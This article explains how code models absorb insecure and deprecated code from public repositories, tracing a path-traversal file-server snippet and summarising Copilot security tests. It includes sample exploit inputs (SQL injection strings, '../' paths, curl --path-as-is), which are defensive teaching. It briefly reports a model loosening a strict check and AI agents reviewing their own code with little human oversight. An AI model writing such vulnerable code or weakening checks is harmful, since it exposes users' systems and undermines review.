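# Insecure and deprecated code patterns that code models copy from public repositories

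## How code models learn from public code

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs, either by completing code that a programmer has begun or by following a request in plain English. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a very large collection of existing code and text. Much of the corpus comes from public repositories, the project folders that programmers publish on sites such as GitHub, and much of the rest comes from library documentation and programming forums. Some of this code has security holes, uses encryption methods that specialists abandoned years ago, or calls library functions that no longer exist, and code models can reproduce any of these flaws.

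Language models write code from a request or complete unfinished code, and people now also ask them to find problems in existing code. One model can do both, and two different models will usually have learned from much the same public code. Whether the review offers any protection depends on what a model learns from its training data.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. In training, the model receives a stretch of the corpus and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token.

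*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained Codex, an early code model. The researchers collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories in May 2020. They removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, then trained models of up to 12 billion parameters on the remaining 159 gigabytes. None of the filters they list concerned security or the age of the code. However, they ran the model's output only in an isolated sandbox, partly because generated programs are often wrong and partly because GitHub hosts some malicious code. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, used a production version of Codex.

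A small calculation shows why this kind of training favours whatever is common. Suppose that in some recurring situation 70 of every 100 programs in the corpus continue in way A and 30 in way B. If the model gives A the probability *q*, its average penalty is

−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

The expression is smallest at *q* = 0.7, where it is about 0.61 (using natural logarithms). If the model gave A a probability of only 0.3, the value would be 0.95. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the corpus, and the formula has no term for whether A is safe.

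Generation can exaggerate the most common patterns in the training data. Most systems pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour the likelier options. At a temperature of 0.2, the system raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales, so if two options start at 70% and 30%, the first rises to almost 99%. A habit that seven in ten programmers share can therefore appear nearly every time the model generates that kind of code. Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for a mid-sized Codex model that had one attempt at each problem.

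Real models are more complicated than this. They generalise across situations that are only similar, and the surrounding code affects what they generate. If the other functions in a file all use B, the model is more likely to use B in the next one.

The probability a model assigns to its code doesn't reliably indicate even whether the code works. Chen and colleagues had a version of Codex write 100 solutions to each of 164 short programming problems. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one solution passed the unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The solution with the highest average log-probability per token passed for only 44.5% of the problems. So for about a third of the problems, the model wrote a working solution but gave a broken one a higher score.

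### One query, written two ways

SQL is the language in which most programs talk to databases. Suppose a website has to look up a user by the name that a visitor types into a form. In Python, a programmer might write either of these lines:

```python
# joining strings
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# parameterised
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
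```

The first line pastes the visitor's text straight into the command. This works for *alice*, but a visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user in the table. This attack is called SQL injection, and with other inputs or queries it can also alter data. In the second line, the question mark is a placeholder for the name, which the program sends to the database separately from the command. The database then treats it as a name, whatever characters it contains.

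The two lines do the same thing for ordinary input, which is a large part of why the first one survives. Someone who wants to teach SELECT in two minutes may well choose it. Students copy it into coursework, which then stays in a public repository. A corpus that takes in every readable file treats that exercise the same as a bank's login page, which the bank is unlikely to have published. Security tests of Copilot and its successors have provided some figures on how often models produce the string-joined form.

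### Catalogues of flaws, and code that has gone out of date

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered catalogue of types of security flaw. SQL injection is CWE-89, and path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a program into opening files outside the folder it should serve, is CWE-22. A CVE is an entry in the public register of individual vulnerabilities in specific software, such as CVE-2021-44228, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j. A program that a model has just written can have a CWE-89 flaw, but it will have no CVE because nobody has yet released it, found the flaw and reported it. Tests of generated code therefore tend to count CWEs, while researchers who want to test whether a model can find known flaws in real software can draw on the CVE register.

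Many tests count flaws with a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Bandit, a free analyser for Python, has a rule that flags SQL queries built from strings. CodeQL can also trace whether a visitor's input reaches the query. Both make errors. A simple rule flags a query built from strings even when the added string is a constant that an attacker can't change, and an analyser misses flaws that no rule covers. Any figure for the share of generated programs with a security flaw therefore depends partly on the analyser.

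Code can also become outdated, without any attack, as the libraries it uses change. A library offers its functions to other programs through an API (application programming interface). When its maintainers decide that a function was a mistake or has a better successor, they mark it as deprecated, which means it still works but they advise against using it. They usually name a replacement and often remove the old function some versions later. For example, the maintainers of the Python data library pandas deprecated `DataFrame.append`, which adds rows to a table, in January 2022 in favour of `concat`, and removed it in version 2.0 the following year.

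Codex's corpus dates from May 2020, before the deprecation notice for `append` existed, so it contained many calls to `append` and no notice against them. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its corpus holds little or nothing. A later cutoff helps only gradually, because the old files remain online after the notice appears and greatly outnumber the new ones for a time.

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers on training data and the quality of generated code, illustrates both insecure and deprecated code with a short web page for registering users. The page builds its SQL command by inserting the visitor's input into a string, and it calls the pandas `append` method, which current versions lack. In a second illustration, a training file fetches the weather with `urllib2`, a module that Python 3 dropped, and a generated program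 uses the same module for a different task, fetching a share price.

Such resemblance is weak evidence of copying, and He and colleagues treat it cautiously. The model's architecture, its later training, the wording of the request and the method of picking tokens also affect the output. Few studies change one property of the corpus while holding the rest fixed, and outsiders cannot trace an output to its source when a company keeps its training data secret. Researchers have come closest to establishing the cause by removing flawed code from the corpus and training the model again.

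### Training after the corpus

After a model has learned to predict public code, developers train it further on selected examples, human ratings of its answers, or automatic rewards, such as rewards for code that passes its tests. This can change what the model writes even if the original corpus stays the same. When Chen and colleagues gave Codex extra training on standalone functions known to be correct, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 28.8% to 37.7%.

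The effect of the extra training depends on what it rewards, though. A unit test that looks up *alice* passes both versions of the query above. A deprecated call also passes if the test machine has an old enough version of the library. A model could therefore keep improving on such tests while still building queries by joining strings. To change this, developers need a signal that distinguishes the two versions, such as a test that submits the hostile input, a warning from a static analyser, or a rating from someone who knows about injection. Current models have had far more of this later training than Codex had, but companies publish little about how much of it concerns security. Results from older models therefore do not automatically apply to new ones, which could do better or worse.

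### How much code AI writes and reviews

Programmers propose changes to a project on GitHub by opening a pull request, which others can inspect before the change goes in. AI agents, models that edit files and run programs on their own, wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). In March the share was 17%. The September figure amounts to 110 million pull requests. Rojas (2026) notes in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub counted pull requests, not lines of code, and included only those where it could detect an agent, so the true share may be higher.

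Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-analysis tools, in which respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

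AI also does a good deal of the code review. By early 2026, Copilot did more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. It made no comments in 29% of its reviews. GitHub presents this as restraint, and it may be, but a review without comments doesn't show whether the code was sound or Copilot missed a problem. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent.

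It is less clear how often a person also reviews the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a seller of AI review tools. In it, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote, yet 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. Public records suggest much less human review. In popular repositories, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents alone had reviewed 59% of the agent-written pull requests that received any review. When pull requests with no recorded review are included, about 84% showed no trace of a human reviewer. Some maintainers read a change without commenting, so 84% is an upper limit on the share that no person read. The two sources also cover different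 populations, since the survey respondents described their own organisations rather than popular repositories. Even so, a large amount of code now passes from one model to another with little or no human reading.

### Two predictions about the reviewing model

Suppose one model writes the string-joined query and another model, trained on the same public code, reviews it. The reviewer might approve the query because training gave this line a high probability in this setting, and it looks like thousands of others. If so, review would catch unusual mistakes but often miss the common ones, which the writing model produces most.

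Next-token training may make a model likely to warn about an insecure database query when it reviews code, even though the same training makes it likely to write one. Besides insecure queries, the training data includes security advisories, library manuals with warnings, lecture notes on injection, and forum threads that tell the questioner never to build a query by joining strings. A request to check a login page for security problems leads into text of this kind, whereas a request to write a login page usually does not. In such text, a warning often follows a string-joined query.

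In the position paper *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should take over most code review from humans. He holds that the ability that generates vulnerable code can, when "redirected toward detection", list types of vulnerability more systematically than a developer reading through a change. But he concedes that when one family of models both writes and reviews code, the blind spots may be correlated, and he recommends specialised security models for the final check. For missed defects in general, he proposes requiring agreement among several independent agents, possibly built on different models. The paper offers no new experiments on these points. Requiring agreement also works only if different models miss different defects, and their shared training corpus is a reason to doubt that they do.

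Researchers can test the two predictions by counting how often review catches the flaws introduced in writing. If the first is right, writer and reviewer should both miss a flaw more often than they would if their failures were independent. If the second is right, a model should often catch in review the same flaws it introduces when writing. The answer may differ between flaws. People have written warnings about SQL injection for more than two decades, but the corpus has no warnings about a function that its maintainers deprecated after the knowledge cutoff, so a review request can't prompt the model to recall one.

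## A file-server snippet that spread from a 2010 post to chatbots

Researchers have traced a short JavaScript file server with a path traversal flaw (CWE-22) from a programmer's 2010 post, through tutorials and more than a thousand repositories, to the output of chatbots. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) gives the main account. People reviewed the code in public for years, and several wrongly declared it safe.

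### How a request escapes the public folder

A static file server sends the files in one folder, such as the pages and images of a simple website, to anyone who requests them. Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, includes all the necessary functions, so a working server takes about ten lines:

```javascript
const http = require("http"), url = require("url");
const path = require("path"), fs = require("fs");

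http.createServer((req, res) => {
  const wanted = url.parse(req.url).pathname;
  const file = path.join(process.cwd(), wanted);
  fs.readFile(file, (err, data) => {
    if (err) res.writeHead(404);
    res.end(data);
  });
}).listen(8080);
```

Here `url.parse` extracts the path from the visitor's request, and `path.join` appends it to the folder from which the programmer started the server. If that folder is `/home/myapp`, a request for `/logo.png` makes the server read `/home/myapp/logo.png`.

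In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder". Suppose a visitor requests `/../../etc/passwd`. The `path.join` function first joins the two parts into `/home/myapp/../../etc/passwd`. It then removes each pair of dots along with the folder before it, first `myapp` and then `home`, which leaves `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts on a Unix machine. The server reads that file and sends it. The attacker doesn't need to know how deep the public folder is. Extra pairs of dots have no effect at the top of the file system, so a request can begin with ten of them.

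The same method gives access to `/proc/self/environ`, which holds the program's environment variables, where programmers often keep database passwords. A request for `/dev/urandom`, an endless source of random bytes, can also crash the server by making the program load data until it runs out of memory.

A safe version checks that the final path is inside the public folder and refuses the request if it isn't. The safe and unsafe versions behave the same way for ordinary requests, as the two SQL queries did.

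### Fifteen years of copies and comments

The oldest copy Akhoundali and colleagues found is ryanflorence's *Node.JS static file web server*, posted in 2010 on Gist, GitHub's service for sharing snippets. Users have bookmarked ("starred") it 543 times and copied ("forked") it to their own accounts 204 times, both unusually high numbers for a Gist.

A commenter called the code vulnerable in 2012, and another raised the same concern in 2014, but someone else tested it and reported that it was safe. In June 2018 another commenter warned that anyone could request `/../../../etc/shadow`, the file where Unix systems keep hashed passwords. In March 2020 someone replied, "I guess you're not familiar with how path.join works", and claimed that the resulting path could never leave the server's folder. That is wrong, as anyone can confirm by joining the two paths in Node.js and printing the result.

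More than half a dozen commenters did point out that the snippet calls `path.exists`, which Node.js had since moved to `fs.exists`. In June 2016, one of them posted a corrected version of the whole program that used the new function but still had the path traversal flaw. The outdated call caused an error as soon as someone ran the program on a recent version of Node.js, whereas the security flaw never causes one.

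Even people who tested for the flaw could easily miss it. The natural test is to start the server and enter an address containing `../` in a browser or in curl, a command-line tool for sending web requests. Both programs remove the `../` parts before sending the request. Someone who enters `http://localhost:8080/../../etc/passwd` therefore requests `/etc/passwd`, the server looks for `/home/myapp/etc/passwd`, and the answer is "not found". It looks as if the server has blocked the attack, but the attack never reached it. With the option `--path-as-is`, curl sends the address unchanged, and attackers can use any other software that does the same. Akhoundali and colleagues believe this misleading test result is the main reason the misunderstanding lasted so long. Akhoundali posted a working curl command under the Gist about 15 years after the code first appeared.

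By then the pattern had spread well beyond GitHub. It appeared in Mozilla's documentation for web developers in 2015 and wasn't corrected there until 2022. In late 2015 it appeared in an answer on the programming forum Stack Overflow, which users updated several times without removing the flaw. In 2016 it appeared under another question there. A developer suspected a problem but couldn't demonstrate it, so the code was considered safe. One of the two pages has more than 758,000 views and the other more than 88,000. Several Node.js courses also taught the pattern. The maintainer of a web development course at a leading US university confirmed the flaw when the researchers reported it, and fixed a newer version of the course material.

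Correcting the pattern is also harder than it looks. The file server in *Node.js server without a framework*, a current page on Mozilla's documentation site MDN, now checks whether the final path starts with the public folder's path. If that folder is `/home/myapp/static`, the check stops a request for `/etc/passwd`. But a request for `/../static-private/keys.txt` would pass, because the path of the neighbouring folder `/home/myapp/static-private` starts with the same characters. Miggo's *CVE 2023 26111*, an entry on a published vulnerability in the file-server package node-static, describes the same weakness. It matters only if such a folder exists, and adding a slash to the end of the public folder's path in the check removes it.

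This history gives some reason to doubt that models will learn from their training data to flag, in review, the flaws they would also write. Writing about SQL injection mostly condemns string-joined queries, whereas some of the warnings about this file server are followed by confident rebuttals. A model could still learn to object to the code from the plentiful general advice against path traversal, but it would have to connect that advice with a program that many people had approved.

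### Scanning GitHub

To find out how many projects contained the flaw, Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for files with keywords typical of the pattern, such as `http.createServer`. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the team's program split each large search into smaller ones by adding words from files it had already found. It collected 41,870 files from 40,546 projects.

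Semgrep, a static analyser, flagged 8,397 of the files. The program then tried to start each flagged server inside an isolated container and succeeded with 4,489. It put a file with random contents at the top of each container's file system, outside the folder that the server should serve. It then requested that file using various forms of path traversal, and if the server returned the random text, the flaw was real.

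The attack worked on 1,756 projects, and its simplest form, a sequence of `../`, was enough in all but seven. The median severity score was 9.1 out of 10, which is critical on the standard scale. The team could exploit only 39% of the flagged servers that ran, so a count based on Semgrep alone would have been far higher. Some of the other servers may be vulnerable to attacks the team didn't try.

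The true number of vulnerable projects is probably well above 1,756. The researchers manually ran the 30 most popular projects that had failed to start automatically, and 9 were vulnerable. The search also missed some projects, and the count leaves out most forks. The most popular project in the set had more than 5,200 forks.

The dates of the vulnerable code are loosely consistent with copying. The number of new cases per year rose until 2017, soon after the pattern appeared in the Mozilla documentation and on Stack Overflow, and began rising again in 2019, when a popular free Node.js course came out. The researchers say they would need more evidence to attribute the second rise to the course, and the number of programmers on GitHub was growing throughout.

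### Patches, and how few projects took them

The team used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the repairs. In early trials, chatbots that were simply asked to fix the path traversal changed unrelated code, and some of their patches opened new security holes. Two of the researchers therefore designed the fix themselves, a short check that refuses any request containing two dots. They instructed GPT-4 to add it to each program without changing anything else.

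The team's software accepted a patch only if the server still started, answered an ordinary request as before and withstood the attacks. It also used the analyser CodeQL to confirm that the new check was in the right place. If a patch failed, the software asked GPT-4 again, up to 20 times by default. It produced valid patches for 1,600 programs, typically by adding five lines to each. GPT-4 could evidently apply a known remedy to a known flaw, but the exercise doesn't show whether it would have noticed the flaw on its own.

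The researchers sent full details to 464 projects, and 63 of them (14%) fixed the problem. The repair rate was 42% among the 31 very popular projects, whose maintainers the researchers contacted privately, and 11% among the 433 that received a public pull request. Some maintainers replied that they used the server only for development or had abandoned the project, and two took the report for spam.

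Leiden University's *Vulnerability in open-source code has been floating around for 15 years* (2025) gives a much more optimistic figure of around 1,600 projects "already patched". That figure matches the number of patches the team generated and tested on its own copies, not the number that maintainers adopted.

The researchers did not notify most of the unpopular or unmaintained projects. The 63 public fixes amount to less than 4% of the 1,756 projects. Unless many owners found the flaw on their own, nearly all the vulnerable copies stayed online, where anyone building a training corpus could collect them.

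### From forum answers to chatbots

Programmers were copying insecure code from forums long before they could ask a chatbot for it. *You Get Where You're Looking For* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) tested Android developers and found that those who could consult only Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who could consult only the official documentation. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) traced insecure snippets from the forum into published Android apps. Later work co-authored by Akhoundali traced vulnerable C++ code from forum answers into GitHub projects.

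In those cases, a person chose a forum answer and pasted it, whereas a chatbot produces the program without the discussion that surrounds such an answer. Akhoundali and colleagues consider losing that discussion a risk, even though the comments on this snippet had falsely reassured some readers.

To see whether chatbots had picked up the pattern, the team asked them for a static file server that used no third-party libraries. In one set of conversations, they did not mention security in the first request, then asked the chatbot to make its program secure. In another set, they asked for a secure server from the start. They repeated each procedure ten times per chatbot, giving 80 programs at each stage, and attacked every program to see if it leaked files.

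| Request | Vulnerable programs, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| File server, security not mentioned | 76 (95%) |
| Follow-up in the same conversation: make it secure | 42 (52.5%) |
| Secure file server, requested at the start | 56 (70%) |

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, produced no secure program at any stage. Neither did the "balanced" mode of Copilot (Microsoft's general chat assistant, not GitHub's coding tool). Copilot's "precise" mode did best when asked to secure a program it had already written.

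Asking for security after the code was written worked better than asking for it at the start. Perhaps a model can detect the problem more easily when reviewing finished code than it can avoid it when writing. However, the follow-up also gave the chatbot a second attempt, and the researchers did not test asking for another version without mentioning security. More than half of the programs were still vulnerable after the follow-up, so a programmer who asked once for a secure version would usually have ended up with a server that leaked files.

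The 95% figure covers one small task and a few chatbots that are now old. The ban on third-party libraries also affected the result, because it ruled out established packages that already contain the missing check.

The cause is also uncertain. Akhoundali attributes the result to "garbage in, garbage out", and the pattern was common in the kind of public code and forum text that such models learn from. But the researchers can't tell whether the repositories or the tutorials had more influence, and they had no model trained without the pattern for comparison. A model that had never seen the 2010 snippet might well produce the same pattern, because joining the folder to the requested path is the obvious way to write a file server.

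### Path traversal in newer models

Tests from 2026 give some idea of how current systems handle path traversal, though on different tasks. The more encouraging result comes from *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), in which Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 each built a web application with file uploads and downloads. The instructions didn't ask for protection against path traversal, but the finished application passed the test for it in all 12 sessions.

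However, the application's design made the flaw less likely. Users downloaded files by job number, so the download address contained no file path for an attacker to manipulate. The agents also used FastAPI and Next.js, frameworks that handle much of a web server's routine work, whereas the chatbots had to write their file server from basic functions.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) set much harder tasks. They took real projects with known vulnerabilities, removed the vulnerable code and asked agents to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. Eighteen of the vulnerabilities were path traversals. Six recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, each attempted every case in three versions, from filling in a function to rebuilding a larger part of the project. Their code worked in 88% of the attempts, but it also passed the security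 tests in only 23.1%.

That figure and the chatbots' 95% can't be compared to show a trend, because Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult vulnerabilities in large projects, while the static file server is a beginner's exercise. It does show that models newer than those in the earlier test still produce the flaw. A reminder also still helps. When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, three of the four models they retested reached about 50% on tasks involving paths and uploaded files. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, hardly improved across the benchmark as a whole.

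One task closely resembles the old file server, though the benchmark classifies it as a different type of flaw. It comes from LocalAI, a program for running AI models locally, which fetches model descriptions from an address that the user supplies. If the address begins with `file://`, the program reads from its own disk. All six models wrote code that removed this prefix, followed any links to other files and read the result. None checked that the file was inside the folder meant for models, so a user could retrieve `/etc/passwd`. The official fix adds this check.

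Wu and colleagues had the original vulnerable code for comparison, so they also found more direct signs of copying than the chatbot test could provide. Their security experts examined 120 failed attempts, 20 from each model, covering many types of flaw. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's published code from memory, including the vulnerability, and sometimes loosened a strict check. Claude Fable 5, which had the best overall score of the six models, produced the most word-for-word copies.

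## Security tests of GitHub Copilot and its successors

Security tests of code models give a model many tasks that have both a safe and an unsafe solution, then count how often it writes the unsafe one. In August 2021, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot this way, while it was still a technical preview. Copilot wrote 1,689 usable programs for 89 tasks, and about 40% of the programs were vulnerable. Researchers still quote the 40% figure, often without explaining what it measures.

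### How the 89 tasks worked

Pearce and colleagues began with the Top 25, a yearly list of the most dangerous types of weakness in the CWE catalogue. They dropped seven types, mostly because they don't show up in a single file or CodeQL can't detect them. For each of the other 18, they prepared three scenarios, which are short unfinished programs in Python or C with a comment or function name that makes clear what should come next. Each scenario contains no flaw yet, but a naive way of finishing it would add one. Some scenarios came from CodeQL's documentation or the catalogue's own examples, and the researchers invented the rest.

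One scenario calls for Python code that unpacks an archive safely. An archive can contain file names that lead outside the destination folder, which is another form of path traversal. All seven of Copilot's distinct programs allowed this. Another scenario involves reserving memory for a person's details in C. The reservation can fail, and a program that doesn't check for failure may crash. Copilot left out the check in all 24 of its programs.

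The researchers requested 25 suggestions per scenario, discarded duplicates and programs that wouldn't compile, and checked the rest only for the weakness the scenario targeted. They used CodeQL to check most programs and checked the others by hand. They didn't test whether the programs worked correctly. They also gave incomplete suggestions the benefit of the doubt. For example, if Copilot built an SQL command by joining strings but stopped before running it, they counted the program as safe.

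Besides its main set of tasks, "Asleep at the Keyboard?" includes 17 versions of one database task, written to test how much the wording mattered, and 18 tasks in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

| Tasks | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 types of weakness, in Python and C | 54 | 1,084 | 477 (44%) |
| Versions of one database task | 17 | 407 | 152 (37%) |
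| Chip designs in Verilog | 18 | 198 | 56 (28%) |

The share of vulnerable programs varied widely between weaknesses. In the main set, it was 60% for path traversal, 58% for SQL injection and 19% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page and other visitors' browsers run it. Copilot's confidence scores gave little protection, since the suggestion with the highest score was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios.

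### Why 40% is not a rate for all code

Every scenario in the main set gave Copilot an opportunity to introduce a dangerous weakness. Much everyday code, such as a function that formats a date or adds up prices, gives no such opportunity. Pearce and colleagues did not estimate what proportion of real code carries this risk. If it were, hypothetically, one function in twenty, and the model got 40% of those wrong, 2% of all its functions would be flawed. The researchers also call their scenarios artificial and point out that real programs are messier and surround each function with much more code.

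The test could also understate the problem, because the researchers looked for only one weakness per scenario. They would have counted a login page as safe if it passed the check for SQL injection, even if it stored passwords badly.

The 40% is best read as how often Copilot wrote vulnerable code, averaged over a particular set of scenarios where a vulnerability was possible. The set includes the same number of scenarios for each type of weakness, however often programmers encounter it, so a different set would have given a different average.

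### What the surrounding code does

The best evidence on why Copilot chose one form or the other comes from variations of the database task, which was to remove an email address from all of a site's mailing lists. With the original wording, 6 of Copilot's 25 programs were vulnerable to SQL injection. The researchers then changed one detail at a time.

| Change to the unfinished program | Vulnerable programs |
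|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Names a well-known Python developer as the author | 4 of 25 |
| Names Hammond Pearce as the author | 11 of 24 |
| Asks for the work "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Adds another database function, written safely | 0 of 18 |
| Adds another database function, written unsafely | 17 of 18 |

Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, and Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few programs per version for firm statistics. The last two rows are an exception, since one nearby function changed the result from no vulnerable programs to nearly all of them, as one would expect from next-token training. The effect can also help the programmer, since a single good example removed the flaw, while a request for security did not help.

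### The 2023 replication

Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the 29 Python scenarios from the main set with a newer version of Copilot. They report that the share of vulnerable programs fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. The starting figure should be 38.35%, since Pearce and colleagues had found 219 vulnerable programs among 571 in Python. The discrepancy comes from one scenario about connecting to a database, for which the replication lists the original result as 1 vulnerable program of 22, while the original paper reports 11 of 21.

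GitHub had changed Copilot itself, announcing in February 2023 a system designed to block common insecure patterns, including SQL injection, path injection and passwords written directly into the code. In the replication, none of the 47 programs for the three scenarios involving such passwords was vulnerable. The filter could have produced this result without any improvement in the underlying model.

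The replication also judged programs differently, which makes the improvement hard to measure. Majdinasab and colleagues used a newer CodeQL, could no longer run some of the original custom checks, and removed duplicates more strictly. The largest difference was in three scenarios about storing users' passwords. Pearce and colleagues had marked programs as vulnerable if they scrambled the passwords with a weak method, but the replication ignored the strength of the method. In those scenarios, the number of vulnerable programs fell from 40 of 61 to 3 of 46. Without them, the overall rate falls only from 35% to 30%, so the change in marking could account for about half of the apparent improvement. Some of that half was probably real, since the replication's top suggestions did use stronger methods.

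Results for other weaknesses were mixed. In the archive scenario, the number of vulnerable programs fell from seven of seven to none of six. For SQL injection, it fell only from 33 of 57 to 23 of 52, despite the filter. It rose from 20 of 68 to 35 of 57 when Copilot wrote code to read YAML, a format for settings and data. Such code can let an attacker run their own code if it uses the wrong loading function.

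### Replaying the moment before a human mistake

Two teams tested whether models make the same mistakes as people, which a vulnerability rate can't show. They found places in real projects where a programmer had written a bug and someone had later fixed it. They gave the model the code that came before the bug, let it continue, and checked whether it reproduced the bug or the fix.

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) tested Copilot on 153 vulnerabilities from public C and C++ projects. They deleted the flawed lines and everything after them, then took Copilot's first suggestion. It matched the original flaw exactly in 35 cases and the fix exactly in 31. Three graduate students then compared the remaining suggestions with both human versions, without knowing which was flawed, and matched 24 more to one or the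 other. In total, Copilot repeated the flaw in 51 cases (33%) and wrote the fix in 39 (25%). The other 63 suggestions resembled neither version, and the study did not establish whether they were secure.

Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, but they tested it only on cases where a human had written flawed code, which makes that result almost inevitable. A model that made just as many mistakes as the humans, but in different places, would look better than they did. A fair comparison would also include cases where programmers had written safe code, to measure how often Copilot introduced a flaw there.

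The paper's yearly figures don't match another claim in its summary, that Copilot was more likely to write vulnerable code when the vulnerability was older. Copilot repeated the flaw about equally often for vulnerabilities published in 2017, 2018 and 2019 (31%, 34% and 34%), but the share of fixes rose from 16% to 26% and then 41%. The 41% is based on 13 fixes among 32 cases, so the trend is tentative.

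In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger replay with ordinary bugs, most of which have nothing to do with security. They used 16,899 mistakes in Java projects that programmers had fixed by changing a single statement, such as a call with the wrong variable or a condition that was too broad. The larger of two Codex models reproduced the known bug 4,452 times and the known fix 2,267 times, a ratio of almost two to one. The ratio ranged from 1.3 to 2.1 across nine models from three families. In most of the remaining cases, the model wrote something else, which was usually wrong.

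As in the test by Asare and colleagues, these are all places where a programmer had made a mistake, so the two-to-one ratio is not a general error rate. It does show that the model often makes the same mistake as the programmer, even though there are many other ways to get a line wrong.

The dates make it less likely that the models recited the buggy files. Programmers had fixed all the bugs by February 2019, and OpenAI gathered the training data for the two Codex models in 2020 and 2021, so if the models saw these files at all, they most likely saw the corrected versions. Old copies in other repositories could still have contained the bugs. A model can also produce the same bug without having seen the file, as it could with the file server, and neither replay can show which explanation is correct.

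Jesse and colleagues also found that Codex assigned about the same probability to the bugs as to the fixes, and a lower one to its other output, so checking for improbable lines would not have singled out the bugs. The bugs that Codex reproduced had also gone unfixed the longest, which suggests that programmers tend to overlook them too. Half of them had survived at least 265 recorded changes to the project before someone fixed them, compared with 106 for the bugs where Codex wrote the fix. This is a rough measure of time, because busy projects accumulate changes faster.

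Adding one automatically written comment about the code made the ratio of bugs to fixes much lower. With these comments, the larger Codex model wrote 5,329 bugs and 5,149 fixes, close to one to one. But the researchers had generated the comments from the corrected code, so the comments could have revealed the fix. When they generated the comments from the buggy code instead, the ratio still fell, but only to about 1.6 to one.

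### Single functions in 2026

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, has tested new models on the same 80 tasks since 2025. According to its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models now write vulnerable code in about 44% of the tasks, compared with 45% in the first report. Over the same period, the models have improved at writing code that compiles, and their code now almost always does.

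Each task is a function with part of its body missing and a comment that describes what the missing part should do. The tasks cover four weaknesses in four programming languages, and Veracode checks the results with its own static analyser. The company benefits from alarming figures, but it has kept the tasks the same across its reports, so the lack of change in the figures is more informative than their level.

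The 44% is an average of two very different groups. Across all the models tested, the average share of secure solutions was:

| Weakness | Secure solutions |
|---|---|
| Broken or risky encryption | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |

In log injection, an attacker submits text containing line breaks so that parts of it appear as false entries in the program's activity log. About 15% of the tasks would have failed if Veracode had tested only the first two weaknesses, compared with about 86% if it had tested only the last two.

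Veracode attributes the split to the context each task requires. A parameterised query is the right choice wherever the data comes from, so a model can learn to use one by default. Preventing cross-site scripting or log injection depends on whether a variable contains text from a visitor, which is often unclear from a single function. The explanation is plausible, but it also exposes a limit of the test. A human programmer who saw only that function would have to guess too, although a cautious one would sanitise the text anyway. Veracode calls the problem an architectural limitation of the models, but its tests can't establish this because they used models without tools, whereas a coding agent can open the other files to check where the data comes from.

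The figures for SQL injection suggest progress since 2021, when Copilot wrote vulnerable queries in more than half of its programs. The tests used different tasks and detectors, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Later training and the many published warnings against string-joined queries may have contributed to it.

Only 30% of the Java solutions were secure, compared with 57% to 63% for the other three languages. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) suggests that models have learned too much from old Java code in public repositories, written before modern security frameworks existed. Veracode did not test this hypothesis. The summer report adds that Java is the only language with a clear upward trend.

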